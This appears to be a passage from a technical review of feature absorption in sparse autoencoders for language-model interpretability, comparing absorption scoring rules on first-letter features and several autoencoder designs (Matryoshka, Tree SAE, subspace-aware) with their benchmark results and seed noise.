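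In their clearest example of absorption, latent 3477 of a top-k autoencoder with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40 roughly tracks S near the start of a token. It missed 682 of the S-tokens in the test set, and 486 of these met the criterion for absorption. Latent 2108 alone accounted for 306 of the 486. It fires on the letters "st" wherever they occur, including in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S, so "st" isn't a child of "starts with S" in the way that "short" is. The two latents overlap on words like "stasis", where the autoencoder uses the more specific "st" latent.

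Zhang and colleagues found the same across 7,067 absorbing latents. Almost none was a subset of its letter latent, and about half of their tokens started with other letters. The first result is less informative than it sounds, because a latent counted as a subset only if the letter latent fired on at least 70% of the absorbing latent's tokens, and absorption stops the letter latent from firing there. Even a latent for "short" that had absorbed the S perfectly would fail this test. The second result doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the spelling of the tokens. It shows that a strict hierarchy is too simple an account of these autoencoders, but the S latent's failure to fire on "stasis" is still a practical problem.

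### Absorption outside spelling

The absorption proof applies to any general feature that accompanies a more specific one, as "noun" accompanies "dog", and not only to first letters. For a feature such as deception, there is usually no list of the tokens on which a latent should have fired, so the same gaps would be much harder to notice.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found absorption in autoencoders trained on visual data, in both a complete form and a softer, continuous one. They concluded that it systematically damaged the hierarchies among the latents. Chanin and colleagues cite work in which a second autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of the first, split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A latent for a person can thus contain the first letter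 of the name along with other general properties.

Zhang and colleagues tested word groups nested within larger ones, such as weekdays within "time", in Gemma 2 2B. The latent for the smaller group fell outside the latent for the larger one in 60% of cases, compared with 13% for random subsets of the same size. Absorption would produce this pattern, but so would latents that never matched the human categories.

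### A fault or a fair compression

Since full absorption leaves the reconstruction intact in the simple case, one can argue that the fault lies in the label rather than the autoencoder. The autoencoder was trained to describe each vector with few latents, and "short" already implies an initial S. On this view, latent 6510 should be labeled "starts with S, unless a more specific latent covers the word".

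Another team, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when sharing a direction is the cheaper code, but they use "absorption" for almost the opposite case, in which the parent direction replaces the children. Suppose $k$ related concepts are present at once, each consisting of a shared direction plus its own part of length $\alpha$, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and lose nothing. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ but loses the individual parts, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is cheaper once $\lambda$ is above

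$$\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

A token contains only one word, so $k = 1$ and the comparison is between $\lambda$ and $\lambda + \alpha^2$. The shared latent therefore never has the lower loss, and the threshold doesn't predict when an S latent will miss "_short". Replacing child latents with a parent latent also discards information, while absorbing a letter latent into a word latent can preserve all of it.

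The more serious problem with letter absorption is that a latent's exceptions are hard to predict from its top examples. There can also be many of them. In Zhang and colleagues' top-k autoencoder with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents, mostly for words or word stems and often their translations. Half of the absorbed tokens were spread across 26 of these latents. A diagram of how the model spells S-words would therefore need dozens of latents, though one might have expected to need only one. Chanin and colleagues worry most about using latents to detect bias or deception, where an unnoticed exception could cause harm.

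Choosing a less sparse autoencoder reduces absorption but creates another problem. These are Zhang and colleagues' averages over the 26 letters for top-k autoencoders with about 65,000 latents. A narrower latent here is one with at least half of its tokens in the letter:

| | L0 of 40 | L0 of 160 | L0 of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a narrower latent fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
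| Chance that the letter latent fires when a narrower one does | 41% | 91% | 99% |
| Letters for which the latent fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Precision of the letter latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the letter latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, absorption has disappeared, but the typical letter latent fires on most of the tokens that start with each of about nine letters. The middle setting has the best F1, but even there more than half of the firings are on tokens that start with a different letter.

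Whether absorption is a fault therefore depends on what the latent is for. It does little harm if the goal is only an accurate reconstruction from few latents. If the goal is to detect S-words, it causes misses, and adding the absorbing latents to the detector causes false alarms, because about half the tokens they fire on start with other letters. Summing all the latents' contributions along the probe direction would count both 6510 on "_ship" and 1085 on "_short". But apart from a constant, that sum is the reconstruction's component along the probe, so the detector would again be the probe, and it would no longer matter which latents fired.

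## Comparing autoencoders on first-letter features

Absorption makes single latents harder to label, but it is useful for comparing autoencoders because the first letter of a token is not in dispute. *SAEBench* trained and scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, and the first-letter task is one of its tests. Researchers who propose new designs now report scores on the same task. These scores are not directly comparable because they come from different scoring rules, and the choice of rule can change which design ranks first.

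### How the benchmark scores a letter

For each letter, the absorption test in *SAEBench* works as follows:

1. Take the tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist of English letters and an optional leading space. Train a letter probe on 80% of them and keep 20% for testing.
2. Use k-sparse probing to find the latent that best predicts the letter. Add another latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, and continue up to ten. These are the main latents.
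3. Keep the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.
4. For each of these tokens, add up the main latents' contributions along the probe direction. If they supply at least as much as the model's own vector contains, the token scores 0.
5. Otherwise, add up the positive contributions of the other latents along the same direction.

If the main latents contribute $M$ and the others contribute $A$, the token's score is

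$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

The autoencoder's score is the average over all the tokens kept in step 3. The charts in *SAEBench* show 1 minus this average, so higher is better there. Most other papers report absorption itself.

Unlike the original ablation-based rate, this score includes partial absorption and works in late layers, such as layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. But it doesn't show whether the model uses a latent's contribution. For example, a latent for the word "sharp" counts as supplying an S if its decoder direction points partly along the probe, even if no later layer uses the S from it.

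### One token under three rules

The formula doesn't specify which other latents to count. The settings published in *SAEBench* have no effective filter, since the minimum cosine similarity with the probe is −1 and the minimum share of the letter component is 0. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes stricter rules to the same benchmark. Under these rules, the mean absorption score counts at most three latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1, which together must supply at least 40% of the vector's letter component. Full absorption requires every main latent to be inactive and one latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 to supply 40% by itself.

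Suppose the model's vector at "_sharp" has an S component of 10. The contributions below are invented. In both cases, the latent for "sharp" has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, and each of the 20 faint latents has a similarity below 0.1.

| | S latent fires weakly | S latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the S latent | 6 | 0 |
| Contribution of the latent for "sharp" | 2 | 8 |
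| Total contribution of 20 faint latents | 2 | 2 |
| Score with the published settings | 0.4 | 1 |
| Score under the mean absorption rule | 0 | 1 |
| Counts as full absorption | no | yes |

The rules give the same score when the S latent does not fire. When it fires weakly, the published settings give (2 + 2)/(2 + 2 + 6), or 0.4, but the mean absorption rule gives 0 because the latent for "sharp" supplies only 20% of the S component.

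A rough calculation suggests that, in less sparse autoencoders, the published settings would give tokens high absorption scores even without absorption. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space, an unrelated direction has an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017 with the probe, and half of these similarities are positive. Suppose all active latents fire equally strongly, and the S latent has a similarity of 0.6 and falls just short of the full S component. With 40 active latents, the unrelated ones contribute about 0.33 for every 0.6 from the S latent, so the token scores 0.36 without any absorption. With 640 active latents, it scores 0.9.

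Absorption should therefore appear to rise with L0, but *SAEBench* found that it fell. Either letter latents fire much more strongly than most others, or the results came from stricter settings than the published ones. The rules that the subspace-aware paper attributes to the benchmark favour the second explanation.

### Errors that don't affect the score

The absorption score depends only on tokens that start with the letter, so a latent that fired strongly on every token in the vocabulary could get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues' least sparse top-k autoencoders came close to this. They showed no absorption, but for about nine letters, the letter latents typically fired on most tokens. Absorption scores should therefore be reported with false-positive rates.

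The score also doesn't distinguish between spelling and capitalisation. If an autoencoder has one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l, step 2 will usually include both among the main latents, and the autoencoder can score as well as one with a single L latent. The test tokens in the usual spelling prompt also don't separate the start of a token from the start of a word. A design with a low score has fewer gaps on the 26 letters, but its latents could still track any of several properties in the grid of letter, case and position.

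### Nested groups of latents

The best-known attempt to reduce absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, from Bussmann and colleagues, which arranges latents in nested groups like Russian dolls. The smallest group must reconstruct the model's vector by itself. More latents then join it, and the larger group must reconstruct the same vector, and so on up to the full set. If $\hat{a}_t$ is the contribution of the latents that join at stage $t$, the reconstruction loss is

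$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|a-\sum_{t=1}^{l}\hat{a}_t\right\|^2$$

The toy model of absorption shows why this can help. In it, the vector at "_short" is $s + w$, where $s$ is the direction for the letter and $w$ is a perpendicular direction for the word. Suppose the S latent is in the first group and the word latent is added later. If the S latent fires fully, the first group misses only $w$, an error of 1. If the word latent absorbs the S, the final reconstruction is still perfect, but the first group reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. Absorption therefore adds a reconstruction error that it didn't add in an ordinary autoencoder.

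Partial absorption adds little error. When the S latent fires at $1-\delta$, the first group's error is $1+\delta^2$, which rises slowly while $\delta$ is small. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of activation, the loss is lowest at $\delta = 0.1$, so the S latent fires at 0.9. If the word latent is instead in the first group and the S latent joins later, the first group's error is $(1-\delta)^2$, and absorption lowers the nested loss. Protection against absorption therefore depends on general latents ending up in the small groups, which is plausible because a small group can't hold a latent for every word.

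*SAEBench* trained all seven designs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka autoencoders had the best absorption scores in the usual range of L0, and standard ReLU autoencoders had the worst. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka autoencoders were often no better than the others on the benchmark's tests.

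Matryoshka autoencoders do less well at reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven designs when the researchers replaced the model's vectors with reconstructions and measured how well it predicted the next token. BatchTopK ranked first, followed by TopK. Most of the gaps closed at an L0 of 100 to 500.

Results for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, followed substantially different patterns on tests that use labelled concepts, including absorption. The researchers suggest that small models represent spelling and similar concepts less robustly. If so, an autoencoder's score depends partly on how well the model represents letters.

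The poor result for ReLU autoencoders also seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found much less absorption in them than in very sparse top-k autoencoders. But the two teams measured absorption differently. Zhang and colleagues counted a token as absorption only if one other latent supplied much of the letter information. Their sparsest ReLU autoencoders had no real letter latent, and the information was probably spread over many latents that each supplied too little to count. The same autoencoders would do much worse on a graded score that adds up several contributions.

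### Latents arranged in a tree

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) keeps the nested loss and adds a gate. The latents are arranged in two or four levels. Each latent above the first level either has one parent at a lower level or is attached to an artificial root, in which case it can fire freely. The gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent doesn't fire. If the latent for "short" is a child of the S latent, it can't fire on "_short" unless the S latent fires too.

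But each latent has only one parent, and "short" is an S-word, an adjective and a word about size. If training puts the latent for "short" under a latent for adjectives, the gate doesn't help keep the S latent active, and only the nested loss discourages absorption. During training, an algorithm changes the tree by moving unused children to parents that have built up a large share of the reconstruction error, without favouring letters over grammar or meaning.

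Cao and colleagues tested the design on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80. Tree and Matryoshka autoencoders had similar amounts of absorption, and both had less than TopK autoencoders. The tree did better than Matryoshka with about 6,000 latents and roughly as well with 49,000. Another autoencoder used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over. It reconstructed the vectors best but had more absorption than TopK.

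The tree also reconstructed vectors better than TopK or Matryoshka autoencoders. Its main drawback is dead latents, which never fire, because a child can't learn while its parent is inactive. In one four-level test, moving unused children brought the share of dead latents almost to zero, but that test also used an extra training loss to revive latents at every level. In their main GPT-2 runs, the researchers applied this loss only at the first level, accepting more dead latents to get better reconstruction.

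Cao and colleagues also show that a latent can fire whenever another does without being a more general version of it. In one of their trees, latent 1343 responds mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it is also weakly active on the political words that latent 15275 responds to, such as "Republican". If we looked only at when the two fire, the political latent would seem to be a narrower version of the time latent.

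They therefore train a probe to detect when the narrower latent fires, and check whether both latents' decoder directions align with the probe. The same test would work for a letter. If the S latent fires on "_short" but its decoder direction aligns poorly with a probe for the "short" latent, the S latent's firing there may be incidental.

### Groups of latents that fire together

The subspace-aware design applies sparsity to groups instead of single latents. The main version for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six latents. On each token, it keeps the 20 groups with the largest overall activation, which gives an L0 of 120, and sets the rest to zero. A second active latent in a group doesn't use up another of the 20 places, so sparsity gives no incentive to silence the "starts with S" latent if it shares a group with the "short" latent, though the incentive remains if they are in different groups.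 The design was meant to address a different problem, that some concepts need several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, for example, the months form a ring, which an ordinary autoencoder splits among many latents.

They compared their design with three others on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120. They also extended the absorption test to ten concept families, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. The reconstruction score in the table rates the model's next-token predictions on a scale where 100% matches the original model and 0% matches the model with the vectors replaced by zeros.

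| Design | Letters, mean absorption | Letters, full absorption | Families, mean absorption | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 99.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 99.6% |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

The subspace-aware autoencoder has the least absorption in every column, but its predictions fall about three times as far short of the original model's as those of the other designs. Its groups are also a little harder to describe. A language model given a description of a unit predicted where that unit would fire with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for the other designs.

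The table shows the setting where the new design's lead on mean letter absorption is largest. The researchers tried three sizes of autoencoder at three levels of L0, and the new design had the lowest mean letter absorption in only four of the nine combinations. At an L0 of 60 and the same size as in the table, BatchTopK's mean letter absorption was 9.1%, compared with 10.7% for the new design.

On full absorption, the subspace-aware design did better in eight of the nine, but this measure may make it look better than it is. A token counts as fully absorbed only if the activation of every main latent is below a tiny threshold. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent that isn't selected has an activation of exactly zero. In the subspace-aware design, every latent in an active group keeps its value, so a slight positive activation is enough to stop the token from counting.

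The comparison on concept families may also be unfair, because the researchers scored a group of six latents as one unit but scored the other designs' latents singly. A unit with six directions can more easily cover all seven weekdays. The families are still a useful check on the letter results. Matryoshka has the most letter absorption in the table but the least family absorption of the three ordinary designs.

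Changing the group size also moved letter and family absorption in opposite directions. In a smaller autoencoder with an L0 of 30, reducing the groups from six latents to two cut mean letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% but raised family absorption from 7.9% to 19.3%. A design chosen for low letter absorption could therefore be a poor choice for other concepts.

For Mistral-7B, the researchers report that mean letter absorption fell from 66.1% to 25.9%. This is weaker evidence for the design because the baseline was an existing ReLU autoencoder with twice as many latents and an L0 of 285 instead of 80.

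### Why the rankings disagree

Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption in *SAEBench* and less than TopK in Cao and colleagues' tests, but the most in the table above. The choice of model can't fully explain these conflicting results, since both later studies used GPT-2 Small and autoencoders of the same size.

The rule and the L0 explain part of it. Cao and colleagues describe counting cases where the main latents fail to detect the letter, which is closer to full absorption than to mean absorption. At an L0 of 60, within the range they tested, the subspace-aware paper's own results for Matryoshka and TopK depend on the measure:

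| Number of latents | Full absorption, Matryoshka | Full absorption, TopK | Mean absorption, Matryoshka | Mean absorption, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 16.0% | 17.0% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| 24,576 | 19.3% | 22.0% | 17.9% | 11.6% |
| 49,152 | 17.9% | 25.5% | 15.4% | 12.0% |

Matryoshka autoencoders have less full absorption but more mean absorption at every size, so the two GPT-2 studies may not conflict on this point.

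The conflict with *SAEBench* is harder to resolve. Its graded score resembles mean absorption, on which Matryoshka did worse than TopK in all nine GPT-2 combinations. In *SAEBench*, absorption fell as L0 rose, but in the 24,576-latent BatchTopK autoencoders for GPT-2, mean absorption rose from 9.1% at an L0 of 60 to 32.4% at an L0 of 240. The experiments also differ in model, layer, training text and number of training tokens, and none of the three papers attributes the reversed ranking of Matryoshka and TopK to any one of these differences.

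Papers also average their results differently. *SAEBench* describes an average over test tokens, which gives more weight to letters that start many tokens. The subspace-aware researchers average over letters and leave out any letter whose probe has an F1 of 0.6 or less. Comparing percentages across papers is therefore risky. Rerunning every autoencoder under one rule is practical. On one consumer graphics card, the *SAEBench* test took 26 minutes for each autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, after a 33-minute setup.

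### How much of a difference is noise

Chanin, who helped build the absorption test, audited other parts of *SAEBench* in 2026. He left that test out because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to measure general quality. So the audit didn't measure how noisy absorption scores are, but it gives reasons to check.

Chanin ran each of six other tests five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. Some scores barely changed, but in one test, which removes 50 latents and measures the damage to a set of probes, the standard deviation was 23% of the average score. He estimates that the scores from two single runs must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations before the difference is reliable.

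Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three random starts each. On several tests, including sparse probing with one latent, a different version scored best for each start. On two of the audited tests, autoencoders scored worse as training went on, and Chanin recommends against using either test. One of them, spurious correlation removal, was among the tests on which Matryoshka had looked strongest in *SAEBench*, so the evidence for that design now depends more on absorption.

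The way the absorption test chooses main latents probably adds noise to its scores. A latent that raises F1 by 0.031 becomes a main latent, while one that raises it by 0.029 may count as absorbing. In the idealised case of two latents that never fire wrongly, a latent at this threshold covers about 6% of the letter's tokens, so a small change in the training sample could move that letter's absorption score by about six percentage points.

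The subspace-aware paper at least reports the spread over three seeds. In its main comparison, mean letter absorption was 21.7% for TopK (standard deviation 3.0 points) and 25.3% for BatchTopK (standard deviation 2.3 points). The 3.6-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, too small to rank the two designs. The 10.4-point gap between TopK and the subspace-aware design is nearly six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance at that setting.
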